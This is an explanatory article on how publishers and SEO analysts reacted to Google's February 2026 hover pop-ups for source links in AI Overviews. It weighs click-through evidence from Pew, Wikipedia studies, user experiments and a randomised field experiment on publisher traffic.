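# How publishers and SEO analysts reacted to Google's February 2026 link pop-ups in AI Overviews

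## What Google changed in February 2026

Google Search answers many queries with AI-written text that links to its source web pages. On 17 February 2026, Google began changing how those links look. When desktop users rest the cursor on a link icon, a pop-up now lists the sources. Google also made the icons clearer on desktop and mobile. The news mattered most to publishers, many of whom depend on visits from Google, and to specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), who work to get websites' pages found and shown prominently in search. Some of these specialists expected the new design to send more people to websites, while others doubted that readers who already had their answer would click on any link, however well Google displayed it.

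### AI Overviews and AI Mode

For most of Google's history, its results page was mainly a list of links. Google's ranking systems choose and order the unpaid links, called organic results. Advertisers pay for the rest, which are either text ads or product listing ads with a picture and a price.

An AI Overview is a summary written by Google's AI that usually appears above everything else on the results page. Google launched the feature in May 2024. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users get one only when its systems determine that generative AI can be especially helpful, such as when someone wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources. Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after searching they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

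AI Mode goes further, replacing the list of search results with an AI-written answer that contains links, and users can ask follow-up questions. By June 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. In February the two were still separate features, but Google has since merged them into what Pichai (2026) called "one seamless Search experience" in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

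Both depend on the ordinary search index. Google explains in its guide for site owners that the system turns one question into several related searches. A question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, for example, might lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Google's ranking systems fetch pages for these searches, and the AI uses them to write its answer and links to some of them. It can cite a page only if that page is eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet of its text. This is why Google tells site owners that the old SEO advice still holds, and why SEO analysts follow small design changes in AI answers so closely.

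Links in AI Overviews were already contentious before February. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked on the sources cited in AI summaries. Southern's *Google Says Links Will Be More Visible In AI Overviews* gives Pew's figure as 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Publishers accused Google of keeping readers it used to send them. Search Engine Journal covered Penske Media's antitrust suit against Google, and The Verge's *Google's AI search results will make links more obvious* mentioned a European Commission investigation into Google's use of publishers' content.

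### Four ways to count clicks

Much of the argument over the pop-up is about numbers, and people often confuse one measure with another. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them.

Suppose 1,000 people each make one Google search, and every results page shows an AI Overview, organic results and ads. Of these people, 600 read the page and stop there. The other 400 each click one link to another website.

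| Where the user clicked | Clicks | Part of all clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organic results | 280 | 70% |
| Ads | 100 | 25% |
| Links in the AI Overview | 20 | 5% |
| Total | 400 | 100% |

An outbound click takes the user from Google to another website, so there are 400 here. Google counts clicks on unpaid links in much the same way in Search Console, its free tool that shows site owners how their pages do in search. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, Search Console does not count a click that only starts another Google search, or a second click on the same link after the user has come back.

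The 600 searches without an outbound click, 60% of the total, are zero-click searches. Studies count these differently, so two published percentages may not be comparable.

Click share is the percentage of all clicks that go to one kind of listing. Organic results received 280 of the 400 clicks, so their click share is 70%. This figure excludes the 600 people who clicked on nothing.

Click-through rate is clicks on a listing divided by the number of times Google showed it. If a gardening site's organic result appeared on 500 of the 1,000 pages and drew 50 clicks, its click-through rate is 10%.

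A publisher can't tell from click share whether its traffic went up or down unless it also knows the total number of clicks. If the same 1,000 searches showed more tempting ads, and 120 of the people who had clicked on nothing clicked on an ad instead, ads would get 220 of 520 clicks. The organic click share would drop from 70% to about 54%, even though organic results would still get 280 clicks and no website would lose a visitor. If instead every kind of listing lost half its original clicks, organic results would fall to 140 clicks and zero-click searches would rise to 80%, but the organic click share would still be 70%.

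### From side panel to pop-up

The pop-up replaced a design that dates back to 2024. A few months after launching AI Overviews, Google added a panel of links to the right of the answer on desktop, which mobile users could open by tapping site icons at the upper right (Google, *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*). The text of the answer later had small link icons too, but on desktop, clicking one changed the source cards in the panel instead of opening a website. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) shows the cards of two food sites swapping places after a click. The same search a minute later could also bring up different cards. In AI Mode, clicking an icon highlighted the matching sources at the right.

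So a desktop reader who wanted to check one sentence had to click the icon, find the right card in the side panel, and click that card to reach the source site.

Some links in AI Overviews kept users on Google. In March 2025, Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews caught linking back to its own search results* documented a test in which underlined words in the answer started a new Google search, while the small icons opened the panel, which linked to outside websites. Google made the underlined links official the following month, and a spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that people found them helpful (*Official*, 2025). Such links were still in use in September 2026, when Southern (2026) reviewed the different link displays and where they led in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*. The number of links in an AI answer is therefore a poor guide to how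 many lead outside Google.

With the new design, readers no longer have to click to see the sources. The Keyword's *Google makes links more visible in AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes a screenshot, released by Google, in which clusters of link icons sit beside particular statements in the answer. When the cursor rests on a cluster, a box opens on the right side of the screen with a stack of several links, each showing the site's name, a line about the page's contents and a small image. Southern, describing the same screenshot, lists site names, logos and short descriptions but doesn't mention a larger picture, so probably not every link has one. Clicking a link opens the website, so readers need one click instead of two and can see where the link leads before deciding.

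Google announced the pop-up, which opens when a cursor rests on an icon, for desktop only. On phones, only the icons changed. Google promised to make them "more descriptive and prominent" on both desktop and mobile. Any effect of the pop-up itself, rather than the clearer icons, must therefore come from desktop searches.

The hover also complicates the click-through rate. Search Console counts a link in an AI Overview as shown only once the user has scrolled or expanded it into view. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to site owners, gave more detail in June 2026, when Google began testing a separate Search Console report on AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted* quotes his reply that a link the user must first "activate" counts only after the user has done so. Mueller was answering questions about cards and clusters in general,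 not about the February pop-up, but the rule seems to fit it. If a site's link appears only in a pop-up on 1,000 results pages, and 100 users open the pop-up and 10 of them click the link, the click-through rate would be 10%, even though only 1% of the people who got the answer visited the site.

For most of 2026, site owners lacked the data for this calculation. When the pop-up arrived, Search Console combined visits from AI answers with visits from ordinary results, and the report that Google began testing in June had no click data. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode became visible only on 1 December.

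### Tests and launch

Google had been publicly changing how it shows links for half a year before the pop-up. On 25 August 2025 Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, wrote in a thread on X, reproduced by Search Engine Journal (2025), that Google had launched link carousels in AI Mode on desktop and would bring them to mobile soon. These carousels are rows of source links placed inside the answer instead of below it. Google was also changing how its AI places inline links, which appear within the text. It trains the model to predict where in an answer people are most likely to want to click out. Stein warned site owners that they might see fluctuations for a few weeks, and called more inline links the company's long-term "north star".

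Google tested a first version of the hover design in AI Mode that winter. Brodie Clark, an SEO specialist, recorded it on video, and Search Engine Roundtable reported it on 1 December in *Google AI Mode Tests Hover Style Inline Links* (2025). When the cursor touched a link card, the sources appeared over the answer. On 10 December, Google announced more inline links in AI Mode, with a new design, and added short statements to some links explaining why a page might be worth visiting (Stein and Zaidi, 2025, *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*). The post did not mention the hover box.

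AI Overviews followed in early February 2026. On 3 February, an X user named Harpreet posted a screenshot of what looked like a new citation style and asked whether anyone else had seen it. Two other search watchers, Gagan Ghotra and Sachin Patel, found it a couple of days later. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) also triggered it on a desktop computer in New York, and concluded that Google was testing the design heavily but had not fully released it.

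Stein announced the release on X on 17 February, two weeks after Harpreet's post. It covered both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Stein wrote that groups of links would now open in a pop-up on hover "so you can jump right into a website to learn more" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Stein also called the new design "more engaging", citing Google's own tests but giving no figures.

On 6 May 2026, Google introduced a link preview that is easy to confuse with the February pop-up. The preview opens when a desktop user hovers over a single inline link and shows details such as the site's name or the page's title, whereas the pop-up opens from an icon and lists a group of sources. The May update, which Budaraju (2026) describes in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, also put more links beside the relevant passages of AI answers and added suggestions for further reading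 at the end of many answers. A publisher who compares traffic from January 2026 with traffic from that summer will therefore see the combined effects of several redesigns. Only the weeks between 17 February and 6 May show traffic with the pop-up but without the May features.

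## The case that clearer links bring more clicks

Barry Schwartz, who runs the search news site Search Engine Roundtable, had followed Google's tests for months before the release. When the site covered the first hover links in AI Mode in December 2025, he thought they should encourage more clicks. He was less sure in early February, when he wrote about the AI Overviews test for Search Engine Roundtable (2026) and asked of Google's many link experiments, "do any of these work?" After the release, he called the pop-up an improvement and expected it to send more searchers to websites than the older design, though Google had given no data to support this.

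Lily Ray, an SEO consultant at the agency Amsive, had also seen the new links and posted on X, "REALLY hoping it sticks!" *Google AI Mode Link Update, Click Share Data & ChatGPT Fan-Outs*, Search Engine Journal's news round-up that week, said that small citations in the text are easy to miss, whereas the pop-up offers "enough context to decide whether to click".

Agencies quickly advised clients on the change. Charlie Marchant, chief executive of the agency Exposure Ninja, tried the pop-ups on dozens of searches. Because the pop-ups showed each article's headline, the agency told clients to improve their headlines. Marchant wrote in Exposure Ninja's *Will Google's New AI Hover Links Actually Increase CTR?* (2026) that click-through rates (CTR) could well rise for research-heavy topics and for purchases that people weigh carefully. The agency expected little effect on simple factual questions.

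Roy (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Link Hover Cards*, gave more detailed advice, telling site owners to choose an image that matches the topic and use the words people search for in titles and headings. Roy also recommended rewriting the meta description, the short page summary that a site owner supplies to search engines, as a "mini answer" with some proof. This could backfire, since readers who already have the answer have less reason to open the page. Agencies also sell this kind of work, so they benefit if the change matters.

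Marchant also argued that people who see a brand's name and headline in a pop-up may remember the brand later, even if they don't click. That may be true, but a publisher that makes its money from ads on its own pages earns nothing from a reader who remembers its name but never visits.

### From noticing to clicking

In the argument for more clicks, a user notices that the answer has sources, rests the cursor on an icon, learns from the pop-up what the pages are, and clicks one of them, though some people drop out at every step.

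Even if clearer icons lead more people to hover over links, traffic to sources could rise or fall, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 desktop users get an AI answer, 300 notice an icon, 100 of those hover over it and 10 of those click through to a source. If clearer icons raise the number who notice to 450 and the later rates stay the same, 150 people hover and 15 click. But if the pop-up tells some people all they wanted to know, the share of hovers that end in a click might fall from 10% to 6%. The 150 hovers would then bring 9 visits, one fewer than before the change.

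The first premise, that people don't click sources partly because they overlook them, has some support. In a usability study of AI Mode described by Growth Memo, a search marketing newsletter, users looked at the AI's text first 88% of the time, ignored the link icons and rarely clicked out. Marchant thought most people scrolled past the old side panel.

Still, few people clicked on visible sources under the old design. When Pew's researchers collected results pages in April 2025, AI Overviews on desktop highlighted up to three sources that users could see without clicking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) based the figure of about 1% of visits on clicks on those first three sources, so the true figure for all cited pages may be a little higher. Perhaps people ignored the panel because it sat off to one side, in which case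 links that open from the sentence itself could do better, but the Pew data can't confirm or rule that out.

The second premise, that people will hover, is the easiest to accept, because hovering takes almost no effort and some people will do it by accident. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people researched a policy question with an AI chatbot and wrote a short essay. The group that could see source details by hovering did so over the in-text citation markers about 17 times on average, but clicked them only about once.

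The case depends most on the third premise, that people hold back from clicking because they don't know where a link leads. Google's Robby Stein made a version of this argument in August 2025, before the pop-up. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2025), he wrote that people were more likely to click links inside AI Mode answers "when they have more context on what they're clicking". If so, a site name and a short description should lead some hesitant readers to click.

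However, the lack of a preview can also lead people to click, since opening the page is one way to find out what it is. He and Liu's experiments suggest that this matters. In the earlier one, reported in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), they gave 394 people one of five versions of a chatbot. One version had no sources. The other four offered the same title, site name and text snippet for each source, but showed them on hover, in a list that users had to open, in a list below the answer or in a sidebar. People with the hover version clicked sources least, an average of 0.32 times each, compared with 0.85 for the list they had to open. He and Liu thought that some people had not clicked because the preview was so easily available.

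The 2026 experiment had a similar result. People with the hover version opened and read a source 1.2 times on average, compared with 2.6 for the sidebar and 4.5 for the list they had to open. They also spent the least time reading sources, about 23 seconds in all. The list's lead over every other version was statistically significant. The participants were paid and were writing essays, and in the second experiment they had to cite at least four sources, so the numbers don't carry over to Google. Someone who needs a source for an essay can cite it after reading only the preview. Even so, the results go against the assumption that an easier preview leads to more visits.

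Wikipedia offers a much larger test, though on a different kind of link. On desktop, resting the cursor on a Wikipedia link brings up the opening of the linked article. Olga Vasileva (2018), a product manager at the Wikimedia Foundation, reported tests comparing readers with and without these previews. Readers with previews opened 3–5% fewer pages, but they came across 20–22% more distinct pages, counting both those they opened and those they only previewed.

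The underlying data, in Vasileva's *Analyze results of enwiki and dewiki page previews a/b test* (2017), cover more than 10 million sessions in each group on the English site. The average session fell from 2.03 pages to 1.95. It makes sense to exclude the first page of each session, since previews could hardly prevent that visit. Without it, readers opened about 7% fewer pages on English Wikipedia and about 5% fewer on the German one.

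Wikipedia's link previews are a hard test of the claim that clearer links bring more clicks. A Wikipedia link usually names the article it leads to, so a preview removes little uncertainty, and it shows a whole passage of the article. Google's icons reveal less about where they lead, and its pop-up gives only a line about each page. Google's version could therefore remove more doubt while giving away less of the content. The main thing optimists have yet to show is that this is enough to outweigh the lost visits.

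### Phones, shared pop-ups and an extra click

Phone users can't hover over links to open the pop-ups. Exposure Ninja puts desktop at only about 35% of searches, which limits the pop-ups' effect even if they work. If desktop also accounts for 35% of clicks on links in AI answers, a 20% rise on desktop would lift the total by 7%. Exposure Ninja saw the limit as good news for firms that sell to other businesses, because their customers often do research on work computers. It is less encouraging for publishers whose readers mostly use phones.

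On a phone, the clearer icons can help users notice sources. As Chapekis and colleagues note, a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". The user then has to tap again to learn what a source is. In May 2026, Gagan Ghotra, who was among those who spotted the February test, said that tapping a citation brought up a vertical list of links. Google was then testing a row of cards that users could swipe through at the bottom of the screen, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). With either design, the first tap opens a set of sources, and the user has to tap again to reach a website.

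A pop-up with several links may also move clicks from one cited site to another without adding any. Suppose 20 people click a source under the old panel, 14 choosing a well-known site and 6 a smaller one. With the pop-up, 10 choose each. The smaller site's traffic has risen by two-thirds, but the total is still 20. Other clicks could come from people who would otherwise have chosen an organic result further down the page. A publisher looking only at its own visits can't tell these cases from an increase in total clicks.

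The agencies assume this kind of rivalry in some of their own advice. SEO Sherpa's *Google's Contextual Overlay Link Cards Are Now Live in AI Mode* told brands that they now compete within "a curated shortlist". In *Are Link Previews in AI Overviews the Solution to Traffic Recovery?*, content marketing consultant Macy Storm predicted a wider gap between the sites that Google cites and those it doesn't. Storm thought previews might bring cited sites more clicks by making sources easier to reach, but did not expect them to reverse the rise in searches that end without a click. Better headlines can help one site take clicks from another in the pop-up without making users more likely to leave Google.

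The third difficulty is that Google later tested a change that made some links slower to use. Brodie Clark recorded the test in AI Mode in March 2026, five weeks after the release. Clicking a linked brand name in an answer normally took the user straight to the website. In the test, the click opened a card, and the user had to click again to reach the site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Tests Changing Some Links To Overlay Cards* (2026) included Clark's video and predicted fewer direct clicks to those sites. Schwartz guessed that Google might want these links to match the February design.

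A card can thus save a click or cost one, depending on what it replaces:

| Link | What happens first | Clicks or taps to reach the website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop icon before February 2026 | A click changes or highlights the sources at the side | 2 |
| Desktop icon with the February pop-up | Hovering opens the list of sources | 1 |
| Ordinary brand link in AI Mode | Nothing | 1 |
| Brand link in the March test | A click opens a card | 2 |
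| Citation on a phone | A tap opens a list of sources | 2 |

Clark commented on the number of steps, and neither Clark nor Schwartz had counted visits. But the prediction of fewer clicks seems reasonable. Someone who clicks a brand's name usually knows where the link should lead, so a card does little to clarify the destination and mostly adds a step.

Wikipedia's developers faced the same issue that month. Wikimedia's *[Epic] Mobile Page Previews experiment* described a test in which tapping a link on a phone would open a summary with a button for the full article. One commenter worried that readers wouldn't know which links led straight to a page, and pointed out that desktop previews avoid this problem because hovering over a link doesn't interfere with clicking it.

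### The five link changes of May 2026

On 6 May Google announced five changes to links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. The desktop preview for single inline links is the closest to the February design. Unlike the card in the March test, it opens without a click.

The extra links beside relevant passages continue the February effort to make sources easier to notice, and they also work on phones. In a search about cycling the California coast, for example, a link to a touring guide might now appear next to a point about terrain.

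A third change added previews of forum discussions, social media posts and other first-hand accounts, along with a creator's name, handle or community. This also tells people more about a source before they click, since they can't tell from a large forum's name who is giving the advice. But the previews may also contain the advice itself. In Google's example, a search about photographing the northern lights, the answer might quote forum users on exposure times. Some readers will want the rest of the discussion, but those who only needed a camera setting won't need to click.

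The remaining two changes have less to do with the pop-up. One suggests further reading, such as a case study of a restored stream in Seoul for someone researching green space in cities. The other labels links to publications that the user subscribes to. In early tests, Budaraju wrote, people were "significantly more likely" to click links with the label. This is the closest the announcement comes to evidence that knowing the source encourages clicks, but Google did not describe the comparison. If it compared labelled links with links to other publications, part of the difference may be that people like the newspapers they pay for. A fairer test would show the same subscribers the same links with and without the label.

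In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026), Schwartz again welcomed the launch of features the site had seen in tests. In Search Engine Land's *Google updates links within AI Overviews & AI Mode*, Schwartz expected the changes to make clicks more likely but asked whether they would be enough. Ray was most interested in the first-hand accounts and, according to PPC Land (2026), thought writing from experience could now "drive additional clicks" from AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Search Now Shows More Links* was more reserved, noting that for most of the features Google had not said which countries, languages or kinds of search would get them.

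Google justified the inline previews on the same premise as the case for the pop-up, that uncertainty discourages clicks. Budaraju wrote that Google had seen that people "might hesitate" to click when they weren't sure exactly where a link led, and that previews would make them more confident. The post included no figures on how often people hesitate or how many click after seeing a preview.

Its example supports the argument well, though. Someone searches for where to renew a passport, and the preview identifies a link as the US State Department's page for online renewal. An AI answer can explain the process, but the user still has to visit a website to apply, and has good reason to check that it is the official one. A preview could plausibly persuade a hesitant user to click here.

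## The objection that readers already have their answer

The sceptics of February 2026 were mostly thinking of the many questions for which people have no need to visit a website once Google has answered them. Some tasks, such as renewing a passport, still require a website however good the AI answer is.

In PhoneArena's *Google is changing AI overviews in search results*, a consumer technology writer called the pop-up "a minor fix" and guessed that most websites would get no extra traffic. Google's AI would still take answers from websites and show them at the top of the page, and Google had not limited those answers to encourage people to visit the sources. The writer also didn't see the point of a pop-up when the sources already appeared at the side, though it might help someone who had scrolled far down a long answer.

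Only two of the 64 people who voted in the article's reader poll expected websites to gain traffic. Another 59 chose "No, and Google is very aware of that fact", an option that combines a forecast about clicks with a suspicion about Google's motives. The voters were few and self-selected, so the poll is better evidence of readers' mood than of what would happen to traffic.

Paul Drecksler, who runs the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, was just as unimpressed as PhoneArena's writer, who doubted that clicks would rise, but his own doubt was that a rise would matter much. Drecksler (2026), in *Google AI results will display links more prominently*, imagined a site that once got 10,000 visitors a day from Google, now gets 1,000, and would get 2,000 with the new links. Its current traffic would double, but it would regain only a ninth of what it had lost.

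The SEO agency Stan Ventures gave the reason for both doubts in its report on the pop-up. It said studies suggested that AI summaries often satisfy people's curiosity without leading them to click through to other sites.

### The argument and four searches

The sceptics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI Overview answers the question.
2. Someone who has an answer doesn't want to open a page.
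3. Link design affects only people who still want a page.
4. So clearer links will bring few extra clicks.

The sceptics probably mean that most readers, rather than all, no longer want to open a page. Taken literally, the first two premises imply that no reader wants to, so clearer links would bring no clicks at all. The weaker claim is more accurate for some searches than for others.

Few people who ask when the Berlin Wall fell will want to visit a page after reading "9 November 1989", because the date is a complete answer. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) covers an interview in which Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said that people want "AI and the web" but that AI can easily replace some sites and not others. A site that mostly lists dates is unlikely to gain much from better links.

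A medical symptom is a harder case, because the reader may not be able to tell whether the summary has answered the question. In an audit cited by Chapekis and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (2025) found AI Overviews on 84% of results pages for baby care and pregnancy searches. The answers were inconsistent and often lacked medical warnings. A parent who trusts a poor answer will stop searching as readily as one who got a good answer. A more anxious parent may want to confirm the answer with a hospital, and a pop-up that shows the hospital's name makes that easier.

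For product comparisons, the second premise is the weak one. An AI Overview can list the differences between two dishwashers and recommend one, but the buyer may still want to see test results, owners' complaints and today's prices, and has to go to a shop to buy it. However, the buyer's next click may well go to a retailer or an ad, which earns nothing for the reviewer who tested the dishwashers.

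The example of a news investigation casts doubt on the third premise. Suppose a newspaper reports that a water company hid sewage spills, and someone searches for the company's name. Some readers want only the main finding, which two sentences can give. Others will want the documents, the interviews and the company's reply, but some of them won't know they want the article until they see a headline about leaked emails in the pop-up. A link can therefore attract new readers to a page as well as help those who already wanted it.

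Nobody has published a breakdown of AI Overviews along these lines. The closest figures are in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which found that AI Overviews appeared for 60% of searches beginning with a question word such as "who" or "why". That category includes both "when did the Berlin Wall fall" and "why is my baby's skin peeling", which give readers very different reasons to click.

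### What people did after seeing an AI Overview

Pew's study also gives the best-known figures on clicks. Its 900 US adults were survey panel members who had installed tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 they visited Google results pages 91,121 times, making 68,879 different searches. The software recorded the addresses of the pages they visited, so Pew had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced an AI Overview. About 18% did. Pew inferred what people had done on each results page from the next address they visited.

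| What the person did next | Visits with an AI Overview | Visits without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went elsewhere | about 65% | about 69% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

People ended their session more often after seeing an AI Overview, as the sceptics would expect if the summary had answered the question. But Pew tracked people's behaviour and didn't ask whether they were satisfied. It counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, so the 26% includes people who gave up or were interrupted. About two-thirds of visits led to another search or to a site that wasn't among the results, and at least some of those people were presumably still looking for an answer.

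Some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates could come from the searches themselves, because Google shows AI Overviews for some kinds of search more than others. Someone who types just the name of a bank usually wants the bank's website and will click on it. Google showed an AI Overview for only 8% of searches with one or two words, compared with 53% of those with ten or more.

Chapekis and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that controlled for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and each person's habits. For very short searches, the odds of a click on a result were still roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared. The gap was smaller for longer searches. The model did not include the subject of the search or the person's purpose, and the researchers make no claim about cause. Agarwal and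 Sen (2026) investigated cause with a field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*.

### Google's objections to the Pew study

Google rejected Pew's findings. A spokesperson told Search Engine Journal that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that did not represent Search traffic. The outlet also raised doubts about the sample size and how AI summaries are produced.

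The charge that Pew used a skewed set of searches isn't very convincing. Pew included every Google search that its panel members made on their tracked devices that month, and the polling firm Ipsos recruits the panel by sampling home addresses so that it resembles the US adult population. But 900 Americans can't represent Google's users worldwide, and the results might have been different in another month.

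A bigger weakness is that Pew ran the March searches again in April, when Google may have shown an AI Overview for a search that had none in March, or the reverse. If such errors were random, they would make the two groups look more alike, and the real gap would be larger than Pew's. The 1% figure could be too low, because Pew would have missed a click on a cited page that Google had replaced by April. It could also be too high, because when a page appeared both in the AI Overview and among the ordinary results, Pew credited every click on it to the AI Overview.

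Aaron Smith of Pew defended the study to BBC News, calling the findings "broadly consistent" with those of web analytics firms, according to Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. An analysis by GrowthSRC Media, which Search Engine Journal mentioned in its coverage of the pop-up, is also consistent with the study. It found that the click-through rate of the top organic result fell from 28% to 19% after AI Overviews became more common. Because the analysis compares rates over time, other changes to the results page may have contributed to the drop.

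Google also told the BBC that clicks from AI answers are of higher quality because people spend longer on the sites they visit. That may be so, but it doesn't increase the number of clicks. Google's better argument is that people are searching more. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, wrote that people were "searching more than ever", and enough extra searches could keep the number of clicks steady despite a lower click rate. But if AI Overviews cut clicks from 15 per 100 visits to 9, including the one on a cited source, searches that show them would have to increase by about two-thirds to make up the difference.

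The same figures give a rough idea of how much the pop-up would have to increase clicks. Suppose again that AI Overviews caused the whole gap, and that clicks on ordinary results stay at 8 per 100 visits. Clicks on cited sources would then have to rise from 1 to 7 per 100 to close the gap. Doubling them would be a remarkable result for a design change, but five-sixths of the gap would remain. Drecksler's complaint therefore holds up well, even if PhoneArena's writer was wrong to expect no increase for most sites.

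### How many visits Wikipedia lost

Wikipedia offers another way to test whether a summary replaces a page, because it publishes daily views for every article and has many articles in several languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Google's staggered launch of AI Overviews. Google began testing them in its main US search on 22 March 2024 but did not bring them to countries such as India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil until 15 August.

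The researchers compared 52,262 English articles with the matching articles in Hindi, Japanese, Indonesian and Portuguese. They measured how much each group's views changed after 22 March and subtracted one change from the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' views would have changed in the same way without AI Overviews. They concluded that the English articles had lost about 15% of their views.

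That figure depends heavily on whether "the same way" means the same number of views or the same percentage. The paper's own table of averages makes it possible to try both:

| Average daily views per article | Before 22 March 2024 | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 (−17%) |
| Other four languages | about 153 | about 133 | −21 (−14%) |

English articles lost 242 views a day and the others lost 21. The difference of 221 is about 15% of the English articles' original 1,458 views, which is the paper's main result. But the loss of 21 views was also a 14% decline for the other articles, at a time when AI Overviews had hardly reached their readers. If English articles had declined by the same 14%, they would have had about 1,261 views a day. They actually had 1,216, which is only about 3.5% fewer. An alternative model that the researchers ran as a check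 found the same 3.5% loss.

The percentage comparison seems fairer. English articles had almost ten times as many views as the others, so a general decline in Wikipedia's readership would take far more views from them even if AI Overviews had no effect. In another check of proportional changes, which gave more weight to the most-read articles, the researchers found a loss of 8.1%. They kept 15% as their main result, partly because publishers' income depends on how many visits they lose.

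Even a loss of 3.5% to 8% supports the sceptics' view that some people who would once have opened a page now stop at the summary. That range may understate the effect on people who saw a summary, since English Wikipedia has many readers in countries that did not yet have AI Overviews. But if the 15% estimate is right, English Wikipedia still kept most of its views.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also found larger losses for articles on culture (about 20%) than for articles on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (about 7%). They suggest that a short summary can answer a question about a celebrity, while people with a scientific question may still want more detail. This fits the contrast between the Berlin Wall and the water company, but the percentages come from the same comparison of view counts as the 15%, so they are probably too high.

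Wikipedia is also unusual because it specialises in background facts that an AI Overview can easily summarise, and AI Overviews cite it often. A newspaper or a shop could lose a larger or smaller share of its traffic than Wikipedia.

### Why the old click rate doesn't settle it

It is tempting to conclude from Pew's 1% that people don't want the sources, and so no link design will help. But the same click rate can come from very different groups of readers. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people who have just read an AI Overview:

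| | Want nothing more | Would like a page but don't click a cited source | Click a cited source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 980 | 10 | 10 |
| Group B | 800 | 190 | 10 |

Both groups have a click rate of 1%. If a clearer link persuaded one in ten of the people in the middle column to click, Group A would produce one extra click and Group B would produce 19, almost tripling Group B's total. The sceptics' argument depends on real readers resembling Group A. Pew's 1% fits either group because it counts only the people in the last column.

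Pew also found that people who saw an AI Overview clicked an ordinary result about eight times as often as a cited source, which suggests that some still wanted a page after seeing a summary. Clearer links might persuade some of the people who click ordinary results to choose a cited source instead, but publishers as a group would gain only from people who would otherwise have clicked nothing.

He and Liu's experiments also suggest that the old click rate could change, since the way a chatbot showed its sources affected how often people clicked them. But people clicked least with the hover version, so a sceptic could accept that design matters and still expect little from Google's pop-ups.

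Without better data, the 1% click rate remains a reasonable starting point for a forecast. In February 2026, 1% or 2% would have been a better guess than 10% for the rate a month later. But a rise from 1% to 2% would still double the visits that cited pages get from AI Overviews, and a site that depends on those visits would notice.

To tell Group A from Group B, someone would have to show some users the old links and others the new ones, and count the clicks. Google tested the pop-up before releasing it but published no such count. PhoneArena's writer expected to know "for certain in a couple of months", but site owners had to wait until December 2026 just to see their own clicks from AI answers.

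## What a field experiment showed just before the change

Pew could only compare searches that had an AI Overview with searches that didn't, and the two kinds of search differed in other ways too. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem by hiding AI Overviews from some people at random. They collected their data between 7 January and 10 February 2026, finishing a week before Google released the pop-up. Their experiment shows how often desktop users left Google under the old design and how often they would have left without an AI Overview, but it can't show whether the new links work better.

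Google was already testing new links in AI Overviews in the first week of February, so a few participants may have seen them early.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Each installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks. The extension also checked their browsing history so that the researchers could exclude people who rarely searched or who used the computer mostly for surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 ended up in the study, according to PPC Land. The researchers dropped 19 people who rated search results for Google, because their searches were unlikely to be typical.

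The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. The main experiment lasted two weeks for each person. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

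Two checks suggest that the AI Overviews caused the differences between these groups. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and both groups clicked about equally often. The researchers also swapped the two groups after the first two weeks. Sen said in Seufert's podcast interview with both researchers, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60% of participants had kept the extension installed. Participants who now got AI Overviews clicked less than before, and those who lost them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. People who joined in late January would have swapped around 10 February, so this second phase, unlike the main results, may overlap with the release of the pop-up.

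The day before recruitment began, the researchers publicly registered their plan as *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). They hoped to recruit about 1,500 people, but had calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. The shortfall therefore matters little for the main result, but it matters more for results that depend on a small part of the data.

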